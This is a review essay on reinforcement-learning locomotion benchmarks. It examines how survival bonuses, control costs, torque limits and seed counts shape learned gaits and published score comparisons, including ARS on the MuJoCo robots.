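*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) reports an average return of 9,668 over five episodes for one HalfCheetah-v5 policy trained with Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3). The paper describes the behaviour as stable running and notes that the original TD3 paper reported a score of about 10,000. If stable running means running on the feet, as it normally would, this return is a usable benchmark for upright cheetahs.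 The control cost is at most 0.6 per step, so the cheetah must have averaged between 9.7 and 10.3 m/s, covering roughly 500 m in 50 seconds of simulated time. An inverted cheetah would have to slide or push itself along at about the same speed to match that return.

That seems unlikely for a gait like the one in the video, but whether the learner got stuck and whether the reward is misspecified are separate questions. If an inverted cheetah scores 2,000, its learner was stuck, because running earns more than four times as much under the same reward. Some other inverted gait might still score 11,000. Testing whether the reward is misspecified would require comparing the best gait in each posture, which means training inverted cheetahs as thoroughly as upright ones. A researcher could start every episode with the robot on its back and end it if the robot turns over.

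Planning methods could also be used to estimate the top speed in each posture. Irpan points to a 2012 demonstration in which Tassa, Erez and Todorov controlled MuJoCo robots without prior training, using the simulator to predict the effects of commands and calculating them in near real time. Such a planner does not learn a policy over thousands of episodes, so the order in which it finds movements matters less. Running it once with the robot on its feet and once with the robot on its back could provide both speeds. It might still miss the fastest gait, because a planner that improves its commands by small adjustments can also settle on a local optimum.

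Experiments on exploration provide indirect evidence on the two diagnoses. In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) trained HalfCheetahs with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of TD3. With random noise on the network's parameters, the mean final return over 20 seeds was 4,961, with a standard deviation of 1,288. They then added an exploration phase before training, in which a simple search drew random targets for the cheetah's average speed and the lowest position of its head, and looked for policies that met them, regardless of reward. DDPG then learned from this stored experience as well as its own. The mean rose to 5,740 and the standard deviation fell to 573.

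Both conditions used the same reward function, so the better policies and fewer poor runs came from more varied early experience. This result would be expected if many low-scoring cheetahs are stuck at local optima, and it supports Irpan's general diagnosis. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 143 to 1,378 points. Colas and colleagues did not sort the runs by posture, so the low scorers may include cheetahs that were slow or unsteady on their feet as well as cheetahs on their backs.

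They noticed that a cheetah that runs too fast may fall, and that its score drops suddenly when it does. So for a policy that has only practised running, lying on the ground is much worse than running. A policy that had practised moving on its back would do better there, and the comparison also needs that policy's return, which is missing.

### The flipped cheetah as an irreversible state

Some researchers treat the upside-down position as a trap from the outset. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied robots that learn without regular resets and call for human help when they are stuck. They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot get back from it to the part of the environment where it started. Their examples include a robot arm that has dropped a peg off the table and a HalfCheetah on its back.

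They modified the task so that the cheetah had to run at a target speed between 3 and 8 m/s, which changed every 500 steps, and they multiplied its motor commands by five. They labelled its state irreversible whenever the body's angle exceeded 2π/3 (120 degrees). Resets happened only on request and put the cheetah back upright.

Their algorithm, PAINT, learns to predict these labels and requests a reset when it predicts an irreversible state. It gives actions that lead to such a state the lowest possible value, equal to receiving the worst reward forever. This in effect adds the penalty for being upside down that the standard reward lacks, so a cheetah gains nothing from any reward it could collect by moving on its back.

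The label is a judgement, because Xie and colleagues set the angle in advance and did not test whether a flipped cheetah could get up. Duan and colleagues made a similar judgement in 2016, when they considered Swimmer, a chain of three links that moves through fluid, the easiest of their locomotion tasks because it has no irrecoverable states, unlike robots that may fall down or flip over. These descriptions show that people who work with the robots regard the position as irrecoverable, but not that recovery is physically impossible. If Irpan's guess is right, the cheetah threw itself onto its back with one burst of force, and a similar burst might be enough to turn it over again.

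Unlike an arm that has dropped its peg, which can make no further progress on its task, a cheetah on its back can still move forward and collect reward, so a learner may settle there.

The experiment also provides a rough count of flips. Xie and colleagues compared PAINT with a method that received a reset as soon as the cheetah flipped over, and both needed around 750 resets to reach their final performance. If the comparison method's resets were spread over its full 3 million training steps, the cheetah flipped about once every 4,000 steps, and more often if the method reached its final performance earlier. These cheetahs evidently flipped over routinely while learning. The rate does not carry over to the standard task, where the commands are only a fifth as strong. It also does not show how many runs would end with a policy that travels upside down, which is the question raised by the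 video, because the resets prevented that outcome by putting the cheetah back on its feet.

### How often it happens

A video can show that at least one learner, with one seed and one implementation, arrived at a behaviour under a given reward. It cannot show how often this happens, particularly when someone has chosen the video because it is striking. Irpan introduces the cheetah as one of his favourite videos and calls the result very funny, and he would not have included runs that ended in an ordinary gait.

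Second-hand stories are even weaker evidence. Irpan repeats several from other researchers, including one about an agent learning to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, while staying brought mostly negative rewards, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. A thrashing Ant has the same incentive to end the episode early, which makes the story believable. Irpan finds none of the stories implausible, but acknowledges that he has not seen videos of any of the behaviours.

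He also gives no count to support his claim that local optima are much more common than reward hacking. He does show that runs often fail. On Pendulum, a simple balancing task, three of his ten runs failed, although all ten used the same settings. He also cites a published plot for HalfCheetah with a modified, sparser reward, in which about a quarter of the runs scored close to zero. These results depend heavily on the seed, but they do not separate local optima from other causes of failure, and one cannot tell from a low score whether a cheetah was on its back.

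Estimating how often inverted gaits occur takes many seeds. If a fraction q of all training runs end upside down, the probability that n independent runs include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. A researcher who runs the customary five seeds and sees no inverted cheetah can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 45 per cent. With 20 seeds the limit is 14 per cent, and with 100 it is 3 per cent. Mania and colleagues came across odd gaits when they trained the Humanoid with 100 seeds.

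This would be easy to measure, because HalfCheetah's policy already receives the body's angle at every step. A researcher could record the share of each test episode that the cheetah spends rotated by more than 120 degrees and publish it beside the return for every seed. The table would also show how many runs ended upside down and whether their returns were higher or lower than those of the upright runs.

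## Experiments that change one part of the reward or the body

Keeping the learning algorithm fixed, changing one number in the reward or one property of the robot, and comparing the resulting behavior can help explain why a robot learned to stand or fall. This gives better evidence than a single finished run, which rarely shows the cause. Researchers have varied the survival bonus, the type and strength of the motor commands, and the penalties on effort in this way.

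### Walker2D with three survival bonuses

In *Learning to Locomote*, Daniele Reda, Tianxin Tao and Michiel van de Panne trained Walker2D with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They used TD3 with a discount factor of 0.99 and averaged ten runs for each condition, using the same set of seeds for all three.

In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) ran their robots in the Bullet simulator, where the reward has six terms, more than in Gym. For Walker2D, the reward adds the robot's speed towards a distant target and a bonus of 1 per step. It subtracts an electricity penalty (motor commands multiplied by joint speeds, with a weight of 2), a stall penalty (squared commands, with a weight of 0.1), a penalty of 0.1 for joints at the end of their range, and 1 for a fall.

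The default bonus of 1 clearly did best. Without a bonus, a basic walking gait was too hard to discover, and the robot learned to fall forward instead. With a bonus of 5, the robot balanced but never took a step.

Reda and colleagues tested every policy without the bonus, whichever bonus it had trained with. Otherwise the scores would mostly have reflected the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 5 per step, a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps collects about 5,000 points. A robot that walks at 1.5 m/s for the same number of steps with a bonus of 1 collects about 2,500 before costs, half as much. Without the bonus, the standing robot scores about 0 and the walking robot about 1,500.

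The test also indicates that falling forward was a local optimum. Policies trained without a bonus scored lower on the bonus-free reward than policies trained with a bonus of 1, even though the bonus-free reward was the one they were trained on. Better behaviour was therefore available under that reward, but the learner did not find it. Discounting is unlikely to explain this, because a lunge that lasts one second collects less than half the discounted reward of steady walking at the same speed.

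The case of the large bonus is less clear. Walking without falling would still score higher than standing, although Reda and colleagues make the reward sound misspecified when they write that the algorithm exploits the bonus and neglects the other terms. To beat standing, a gait must be five times as reliable with a bonus of 5 as with a bonus of 1. The learner probably stopped at standing because every clumsy step it tried risked a fall that would lose too many bonuses.

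In both cases, changing only the bonus got the robot walking. A designer can therefore sometimes keep training from getting stuck in a local optimum by changing the reward, even if walking already earns the highest return under the original reward.

The experiment covers only one robot and three values, so it does not show that 1 is the best bonus. For TD3 on this walker, 0 is too low and 5 is too high, but the best value could be almost anywhere in between. The values also do not carry over directly to MuJoCo. Bullet's policies act 60 times per simulated second and Gym's Walker2d policies 125 times, so a discount factor of 0.99 covers about twice as much simulated time in Bullet. The default bonuses can also differ. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the Humanoid's bonus as 5 in MuJoCo and 2 in Roboschool, on which Bullet's tasks are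 based.

### The bonus under other algorithms

Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms may respond differently from TD3. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that they do. They trained Bullet's Hopper and Walker2D with and without the bonus, using four algorithms and ten runs per condition. They measured how far the best robot from each run travelled, which excludes the bonus from the comparison, as Reda and colleagues' test does.

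| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | walks | stands still |
| PPO | falls after a few steps | travels farther |
| TD3 | fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | travels farther |
| SAC | walks in most runs | similar average distance, smaller differences between runs |

The TD3 row matches Reda and colleagues' result for a bonus of 0. But the effect is reversed for OpenAI-ES, and even the default bonus of 1 is large enough to stop the robot from walking.

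OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy, makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores each copy by its total reward over an episode, and moves the network towards the copies that did well. The robot's commands have almost no noise, so a copy that happens to find a stable posture can hold it for 1,000 steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) explores by adding noise to the commands, especially early in training. Milano and Nolfi suggest that this noise forces the robot to learn to walk despite strong disturbances, which is much harder and makes a reward for staying upright more useful. Pagliuca and colleagues had earlier proposed that the noise also keeps PPO from settling into a motionless pose.

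This cannot be the whole explanation, because TD3 also learns a deterministic policy and still needed the bonus on Walker2D. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the algorithms must also differ in how well they explore. They cite soft actor-critic (SAC), which depends less on the bonus and adds a reward for varied commands. Discounting may also matter, because OpenAI-ES sums the reward over the whole episode without discounting, so an early fall forfeits the reward for all the distance the robot could still have covered. A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 gives very little weight to rewards beyond the next few seconds.

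Milano and Nolfi also tested a third task, Bipedal Hardcore, in which all four algorithms learned to walk without the bonus. Adding the bonus reduced the distance that each one travelled. They interpret this to mean that the bonus helps algorithms that cannot start learning without it and hinders those that can.

Settings within one algorithm can matter as well. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) searches over reward weights and learning settings together, and warns that the best combinations for Ant and Humanoid work only as a set. The best PPO settings included discount factors of 0.964 for Ant and 0.962 for Humanoid. The implied penalty for falling is c/(1 − γ), so a bonus of 1 gives a penalty of about 28 points for Ant, compared with 100 at the usual discount factor of 0.99. An experiment that varies the bonus but keeps the discount factor at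 0.99 therefore finds the best bonus only for that discount factor.

### Building up a reward term by term

OpenAI-ES had already produced motionless robots in Pagliuca and colleagues' experiments with Bullet's full reward. On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2D it earned more reward than PPO, but the PPO robots were much better at walking towards the target. In most runs, the evolved robots held a posture that let them stay still, collecting the survival bonus and avoiding the penalties. Even HalfCheetah did this, because Bullet, unlike Gym, gives it that bonus. The Humanoid could not stand still, so it moved on the spot, which delayed its fall.

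Pagliuca and colleagues then rewarded speed alone and added terms back only where the robots went wrong. They ran each version ten times. Hopper and Walker2D needed no other terms. Some HalfCheetahs did not use all their joints properly, and the 0.1 penalty for joints at their limits corrected this in every run.

With those two terms, some Ants slid forward and fell, and others did not move. A bonus of 0.01 per step and a stall cost with the same weight produced fairly good walking in all ten runs. That bonus is a hundredth of Bullet's default and far too small to outweigh the reward for walking, but it still helped.

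The Humanoid exploited the simulator by pushing its joints past their limits for several steps, which made the simulator apply torque to push them back. It then reversed its motors so that both torques acted in the same direction, and launched itself towards the target before falling. No real motor could produce this jump. Pagliuca and colleagues penalized pushing joints past their limits, raised the bonus to 0.75 and added a small penalty for facing away from the target. Most runs then went well, but with three changes at once it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

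When Pagliuca and colleagues trained PPO on the rewards they had built for OpenAI-ES, it did much worse than on the original rewards, except on the Humanoid. PPO never began to improve on Hopper and Walker2D, and on HalfCheetah and Ant it improved at first and then deteriorated. They conclude that PPO needs a bonus about as large as the one in the original rewards, both to start improving and to avoid deteriorating later.

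### Joint angles instead of torques

A policy can control a joint by setting its torque directly, as in most locomotion benchmarks. Alternatively, it can choose a target angle and leave the torque to a simple controller, which applies

τ = −k_p(q − q̄) − k_d q̇

Here τ is the torque, q is the joint's current angle, q̄ is the target and q̇ is the joint's speed. The designer chooses the constants k_p and k_d. The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second works like a damper. If k_p is 100 newton metres per radian and a knee sags 0.1 radians from its target, the controller pushes back with 10 newton metres, although the policy's output has not changed.

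A policy that always outputs the same suitable joint angles can keep a robot standing, because the joints are pushed back towards those angles when the robot sways. A network can learn a constant output easily, since it only has to ignore its inputs. A constant torque doesn't correct for swaying, so a torque policy has to learn to react before it can stand. Reda and colleagues found that this difference made joint-angle policies more likely to settle into standing, which the survival bonus rewards. The effect was strongest in Walker2D. Joint-angle policies often learned faster at the start but could end with lower returns than torque policies.

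Reda and colleagues had to help the joint-angle policies avoid standing still. They raised the standard deviation of the exploration noise from 0.1 to 0.2 for all robots except Walker2D. For the first 180,000 steps, they started Walker2D in varied poses, with joint angles up to 30 per cent of the way to their limits, then returned to the usual nearly fixed pose. The comparison with torque control therefore changes more than the type of command, and the published learning curves probably understate how easily joint-angle policies get stuck standing still.

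Joint angles had worked better than torques in earlier research on imitating recorded movements. Reda and colleagues think this is because the recording already supplies reasonable angles, which the policy only has to adjust. They add that the benchmarks' rewards and starting poses were designed for torque control. A benchmark robot switched to joint angles may therefore stand still under a bonus that caused no trouble with torques.

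### Stronger and weaker motors

The torque limit determines how hard a robot can push. In *Learning locomotion*, Abdolhosseini (2019) trained robots with PPO and multiplied the default limits by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. According to Reda and colleagues' summary, higher limits gave higher returns, while lower limits made training more likely to get stuck at a local optimum. Below a certain threshold, the robots failed to walk.

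A robot with high torque limits can recover from a bad step with one hard push, so more of its early attempts succeed. But high limits also allow movements that no animal or real machine could make, and Reda and colleagues warn that they tend to produce unnatural behaviour. The reward has no term for how natural a gait looks, so the setting with the best return may have the least realistic movement.

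Realistic limits from the start could hinder training, so Abdolhosseini began with generous limits and tightened them gradually. He reports more realistic motion without a loss of performance. This suggests that weaker robots can often walk but have trouble learning to do so from scratch.

Changing the torque limit can also change the reward. Gym computes the control cost from the motor command, which the simulator scales to a torque. If the limit rises by a factor of 1.6, the same torque needs a command 0.625 times as large and incurs 39 per cent of the original control cost. Where the penalty works this way, an experiment that strengthens the motors also reduces the control penalty for a given torque.

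### Why policies use full force

Trained policies often switch their motors between full force in one direction and full force in the other, a pattern called bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues trace this to weak or missing penalties on motor commands in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021).

Their argument uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem that gives conditions for the best command at each moment. They assume that a command's effect on the robot's motion is proportional to its size. Let a be the command to one motor, between −1 and 1, and let b be the future reward that each unit of command adds in the robot's current position. The best command is the one that maximizes b × a minus its cost:

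- With no cost, the best command is 1 if b is positive and −1 if b is negative. Partial force is never better.
- With a cost equal to the size of the command, |a|, the best choice is full force if b is greater than 1 or less than −1, and no force if b lies between them.
- With a squared cost, wa², the best command is b/(2w), or full force if that falls outside the range.

Gym's rewards use a squared cost with weight w, which can favour partial force, but full force is best whenever b is at least 2w. For Hopper and Walker2d, 2w is 0.002 points, equivalent to 0.016 mm of forward progress. Almost any useful push gains more than that, so the control cost has practically no influence on the choice between gentle and violent movements in these two tasks. The threshold is 1 cm for each HalfCheetah motor and 5 cm for each Ant motor. These figures rely on the simplifying assumption about motion, but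 the differences between tasks are so large that they probably hold roughly in the simulator.

Seyde and colleagues tested policies that use only extreme motor commands on the DeepMind Control Suite. In four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, they replaced the usual Gaussian distribution of commands with a weighted random choice between the minimum and maximum for each motor. These policies generally performed as well as the Gaussian ones and were about as robust to changes in the robots' masses or friction and to sensor disturbances. The Gaussian policies could use partial force, but they also used mostly extreme commands on several tasks, including walking and running.

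A policy restricted to extreme commands might score well only because large random commands explore more widely. To judge the final behaviour separately from exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained restricted policies to copy unrestricted ones that had already been trained. The copies did well on every task tested except the Humanoid, so on the other tasks the original policies evidently made little use of partial force.

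Most of the tasks in the study have no command penalty, and in that respect they resemble Gym's Hopper and Walker2d more than its Ant. Two settings per motor can be enough to score well on such a task, so a good score does not show that an algorithm has learned fine control.

### When a penalty stops the robot from moving

A larger control penalty can create the motionless robots that Duan and colleagues warned about. Seyde and colleagues tested this on three tasks, a pole on a cart, a walker and a four-legged robot, using versions in which most behaviour earned no reward. Normal policies learned the cart and walker tasks when there was no control penalty. With the penalty, they learned to avoid it by not using their motors and ended with returns of about zero. Extreme-only policies solved the tasks despite the penalty, because their squared commands incurred the same penalty at every step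 and they could not reduce it by moving less.

Both kinds of policy had the same reward and one of them found a solution, so doing nothing was a local optimum for the other. The standard HalfCheetah reward is less prone to this problem because any forward progress increases it from the first step.

Penalties had milder effects where the reward was frequent enough to learn from. Seyde and colleagues added a squared penalty, a penalty on changes between successive commands, or both to Walker and Quadruped tasks. The commands became smaller and smoother as intended, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances. The researchers also scored the policies under the original reward, as Reda and colleagues had done for the bonus, and found that the Quadruped performed worse.

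The best control-cost weight is hard to guess. *Rewarded soups* (2023) compares humanoids trained in the Brax simulator with weights of 0, which it labels risky, and 1, which it labels cautious. Averaging the parameters of the two networks gave intermediate policies with a good balance of speed and effort, although training directly with a weight of 0.5 did slightly better. Gym's default for the Humanoid is 0.1, much closer to the risky setting.

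Adding another command penalty does not necessarily help either. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a method that combines a small penalty on commands with potentials based on the robot's energy. With the command penalty alone, results were 15.8 per cent worse on Ant and 14.1 per cent worse on Hopper than with the full method.

### Smoother movement and less energy

*Learning to Locomote* and the studies of command size report little about how the gaits look. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (2018) notes that robots trained to get from one place to another without falling usually move jerkily. Many robotics researchers therefore penalize energy use or rapid changes in the commands. Their robots mostly follow a set speed or a recorded movement instead of running as fast as possible, so the results are only indirect evidence about the benchmarks.

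A modest penalty on power can reduce consumption with little increase in speed error. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that raising the weight on power from 0 to 0.1 cut consumption from 17.7 to 16.2 watts and raised the speed error from 7.9 to 8.3 per cent. The body's average height stayed at 0.23 m, so the robot did not save power by crouching.

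Humanoid studies show a similar trade-off. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a stronger smoothness penalty lowered every measure of roughness and energy, but the reward for following the target speed fell from 39.02 to 36.02. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), removing the smoothness penalties helped a humanoid controller follow unfamiliar movements more successfully, but its commands changed 2.7 times as much from step to step. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports that heavy penalties on command changes can produce smooth motion but need tuning for each task. Without any such penalty, the motion was jittery and the feet could chatter on the ground.

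In one of these studies, *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used Gymnasium's Humanoid-v5 with a different reward, which set a target speed of 0.5 m/s. They paused training at intervals and, if progress had stalled, could raise the penalty on fast-moving joints. Over three seeds, joint acceleration was 26 to 32 per cent lower than with ordinary PPO and two other methods, but the robots fell sooner.

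In a single long run, joint acceleration was 59.5 per cent lower than with a fourth method. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds, the reduction was 7.2 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so one run can establish little about the effect of a reward weight.

In the long run, total torque rose by 6 per cent while joint speeds fell by 35 per cent. The robot became smoother because the policy concentrated its movement in a few joints and held the others nearly still. It fell after only about 124 steps, or 1.9 seconds, per episode. Stiffness can therefore lower joint acceleration just as a good gait can, and a penalty on acceleration does not separate the two.

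Removing effort terms can also make a gait less natural. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023) tested rewards for simulated human bodies driven by muscles. Only the full reward, which combined several effort terms with a penalty for pain, produced human-like walking with low muscle activity in all the models.

Some researchers avoid choosing a fixed penalty weight. *ECO* (2026) sets a limit on energy use and trains a humanoid to walk within it, using about 2.3 times less energy than a PPO baseline. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) applies only the energy-saving updates that do not conflict with the task, which cut energy use by 64 per cent on standard locomotion benchmarks at comparable task performance. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) used constraints in a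 similar way on a humanoid that only had to stand. The control penalty fell by 80 per cent compared with the original fixed-weight reward while the average reward stayed almost the same, so much of the effort under the original weight had contributed almost nothing to the task.

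## Published score comparisons and what they measured

A survival bonus can help one algorithm and trap another in a degenerate solution, so its size affects which algorithm ranks higher in a published comparison. The bonus also counts toward the score, so when a paper reports only returns, readers cannot separate the points a robot earned for staying upright from those it earned for moving. Mania and colleagues ran into both problems in 2018 when they tested a deliberately simple learning method on the Gym robots.

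### Augmented Random Search

The method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), trains a linear policy, a matrix M that converts the robot's inputs into motor commands. All entries of M start at zero, so the first policy leaves the motors off. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw N random matrices of the same size as M. Each one, written δ, is a direction in which M could change.
2. For each δ, run one episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
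3. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the top b.
4. Update the matrix: M ← M + α/(bσ) × Σ(r₊ − r₋)δ

Here α sets the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the returns from the directions kept. If M + νδ scores 300 points and M − νδ scores 200, the update moves M towards M + νδ. Dividing by σ prevents huge steps late in training, when a slight change can make a good runner fall and the returns vary widely. Without this division, the steps on Humanoid would have been a thousand times larger at round 300 than at the start. ARS also had to normalize each input using its running mean and standard deviation to learn Humanoid at all.

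Like OpenAI-ES, ARS explores by changing the policy between episodes and sums rewards without discounting. Both features affect how ARS responds to a survival bonus.

### What the Humanoid thresholds require

Researchers often measure learning speed by counting the episodes until the average return reaches a threshold. According to Mania, Guy and Recht, Gu and colleagues had used a threshold of 2,500 for Humanoid, and Rajeswaran and colleagues 5,280. But a Humanoid earns almost 5,000 points by standing still, and falling forward at the very end can bring its total above 5,000. Mania, Guy and Recht therefore considered neither threshold meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000, as Salimans and colleagues had in their work on evolution strategies (ES).

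The table shows how much of each threshold a robot earns by standing, and how far it must travel without falling to earn the rest. The thresholds for the other three robots also come from Rajeswaran and colleagues. The calculation uses the version 5 weights and leaves out control and contact costs.

| Robot | Threshold | Points for standing | Share of threshold | Distance needed for the rest | Average speed |
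|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,000 | 32% | 17 m | 2.1 m/s |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 1,000 | 23% | 27 m | 3.4 m/s |
| Ant | 3,580 | 1,000 | 28% | 129 m | 2.6 m/s |
| Humanoid (Gu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 200% | none | none |
| Humanoid (Rajeswaran and colleagues) | 5,280 | 5,000 | 95% | 3.4 m | 0.2 m/s |
| Humanoid (Mania and colleagues) | 6,000 | 5,000 | 83% | 12 m | 0.8 m/s |

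A Humanoid can score 2,500 by balancing for 500 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and 5,280 by shuffling just 3.4 m in 15 seconds. Passing the 6,000 threshold requires moving, but a slow walk is enough.

The earlier algorithms could have reached the thresholds without producing standing robots. A Humanoid running at 4 m/s earns 10 points per step before costs, so it would reach 5,280 in 528 steps even if it then fell. The robot that shuffles for 15 seconds earns the same return.

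The bonus also makes large differences in distance travelled look small. The best ARS policy scored 11,600 on Humanoid, about 2.2 times the threshold of 5,280. If the robot stays up for the whole episode in both cases, 5,000 points of each score come from standing, which leaves 6,600 and 280. The robot with the higher score has therefore travelled about 24 times as far, at an average speed of at least 5.3 m/s.

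### Why the bonus trapped ARS

With the default rewards, ARS found policies that made the robots stand still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues considered these policies likely local optima. They argued that a robot has to try movements that make it fall early on to discover a gait, and that the survival bonus discourages trying them.

Suppose ARS has found a matrix M that keeps the Humanoid standing, for a return of about 5,000. One altered version of M makes it stagger 2 m forward and fall after 200 steps. With the survival bonus, this attempt scores about 1,000 points for staying up and 167 for the distance, so the update moves M away from staggering. Without the bonus, staggering scores 167 and standing scores nothing, so the update moves M towards staggering.

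Standing still is harder to beat without discounting, because a Humanoid walking at 1 m/s has to be about five times as reliable at staying upright as it would with discounting.

Mania and colleagues think the designers probably included the bonus to help train stochastic policies. Such a policy's random commands keep the robot moving anyway. Milano and Nolfi's later results for PPO and OpenAI-ES fit this explanation, but their results for TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, do not.

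### Training on one reward and testing on another

Mania and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the survival bonus from the reward during training. They then tested the finished policies on the default reward, averaging over 100 episodes. They took the other algorithms' scores from earlier papers, which had trained on Gym's default rewards.

One can object that ARS received help that its rivals did not, because the researchers saw how it failed on these tasks and removed the reward term responsible. If the benchmark is partly a test of escaping from a motionless pose, ARS did not pass that part. A paper that claims its algorithm learns faster on a task should arguably train every algorithm on the same task.

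ARS trained without the survival bonus, but it was evaluated on the same default reward as the other algorithms, and training without the bonus can be a handicap in that evaluation. Suppose one Humanoid runs at 4 m/s and falls after 500 steps, while another walks at 1 m/s for all 1,000. Without the bonus, the runner scores 2,500 and the walker 1,250, so training favours the runner. On the default reward, which includes the bonus, the runner scores 5,000 and the walker 6,250. ARS therefore trained on an objective that gave less weight to staying upright than its evaluation did.

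Removing the bonus for every algorithm would not have been fairer, since TD3's walkers fell forward without it in *Learning to Locomote*. But the default reward favors algorithms that explore with noisy commands. In practice, the bonus acts like any other training setting, and its best value differs between algorithms. A fair comparison would tune the bonus for each algorithm over the same range, count the episodes spent on tuning, and test all the policies on one reward.

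Because Mania, Guy and Recht did not run that comparison, their claim that ARS needs as few episodes as its rivals is weaker for the four robots with a survival bonus. The claim is unaffected for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which have no such bonus. Their claim that linear policies can score very highly on these tasks is also unaffected, because it does not depend on how the rivals trained.

### What ARS achieved

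The next table gives the average number of episodes that ARS and two other methods needed to reach the thresholds. The ARS column is for the version with all the refinements described above. The natural gradient method is the one Rajeswaran and colleagues used to train linear policies. Mania and colleagues estimated its Humanoid figure from published learning curves.

| Task | Threshold | ARS | Natural gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
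|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 427 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

ARS needed fewer episodes than TRPO on every task with figures for both except Walker2d. The episode counts are averages over only three seeds, and for each task the researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest count on those same seeds. In their conclusion, they ask whether a fair count should include the episodes spent on every setting tried, and they note that enough tuning can make any method look efficient.

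Episodes also differ in length, so in a count of episodes, an attempt that ends in a fall after 50 steps counts as much as a full one of 1,000. Counting steps instead did not change the order of ARS and TRPO in the cases Mania and colleagues checked, though the thresholds differed slightly. ARS needed fewer steps than TRPO on Hopper (2.0 million versus 4.6 million) but more on Walker2d (8.1 million versus 4.8 million).

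An algorithm can reach a score threshold quickly without reaching the highest score. On HalfCheetah, which has no survival bonus, ARS scored about 5,000 after 10 million steps, compared with roughly 11,500 for SAC.

The best ARS scores were 11,600 on Humanoid and 11,389 on Walker2d, well above anything Mania, Guy and Recht had found in the literature. Each is the maximum over all the settings and the three seeds, so it shows what a linear policy can do but is little guide to a typical run. At 125 points per metre, the Walker2d score implies an average speed of about 10.4 m/s for eight seconds, close to the pace of a world-record 100 m sprint. A gait this fast may be partly a product of the simulator. The researchers warn that an algorithm can win a simulated comparison by exploiting particularities of the simulator.

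### A hundred seeds

On a machine with 48 processors, ARS took a median of 21 minutes to reach a score of 6,000 on Humanoid. Evolution strategies had needed about 15 times as much total processor time. This speed allowed Mania and colleagues to repeat the training with 100 new seeds per task, using the settings they had already chosen.

ARS succeeded on about 70 per cent of the seeds for every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded on 20 per cent. At that rate, three independent runs all fail about half the time, so another team running the same code on Walker2d with three seeds could easily have concluded that ARS does not work.

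HalfCheetah was the task least sensitive to the seed. The SAC paper tested seed sensitivity only on HalfCheetah, so its test probably covered only the easiest case.

The 100 Humanoid runs also produced unexpected gaits. Some robots hopped on one leg, some walked backwards, and others moved in a swirling motion. The backward walkers presumably faced away from the rewarded direction as they moved in it, since moving the other way loses points. The reward formula does not depend on which way the robot faces or how many legs it uses.

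These gaits appeared on seeds where training was slower. Mania and colleagues present them as evidence that the search can settle on many different solutions. They do not list the return for each gait, so readers cannot tell whether the hoppers eventually scored as well as the ordinary walkers. If they did, hopping and walking would earn similar returns, and readers could not tell from a table of returns which gait an algorithm had learned.

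### Later work that changed the bonus

*ClipUp* (Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava, 2020) used a similar search method and compared two ways of turning its results into policy updates. The researchers also saw robots stand still to collect the bonus, and they adopted the same remedy, removing it for Walker2d and Humanoid. They ran each method 30 times per task, and both scored above 6,000 on Humanoid. Both methods trained on the altered reward, so the change gave neither an advantage.

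What a score of 6,000 means depends on whether the tests restored the survival bonus, which is unclear from the description of the experiment. To reach that score in 15 seconds, the robot has to travel 12 m if the bonus is included and 72 m, at nearly 5 m/s, if it is not.

In *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks with a method that transfers what it learns in short episodes to full-length ones. They subtracted the 5-point survival bonus during Humanoid training after finding that it encouraged standing still, and ran 20 trials. They presented this as a fix for Humanoid, although Hopper, Walker2d and Ant also have survival bonuses.

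The software library presented in *EvoTorch* (2023) keeps a bonus for Humanoid but delays it, with the stated aim of having it take effect once the robots have learned to walk. The bonus is zero for the first 400 steps, then rises steadily to 10 points per step at step 700 and stays there. A robot that stands for all 1,000 steps would still collect about 4,500 points, almost as much as under the default. The schedule can only work if the search finds a way to move before it finds a way to balance for 400 steps, or six seconds.

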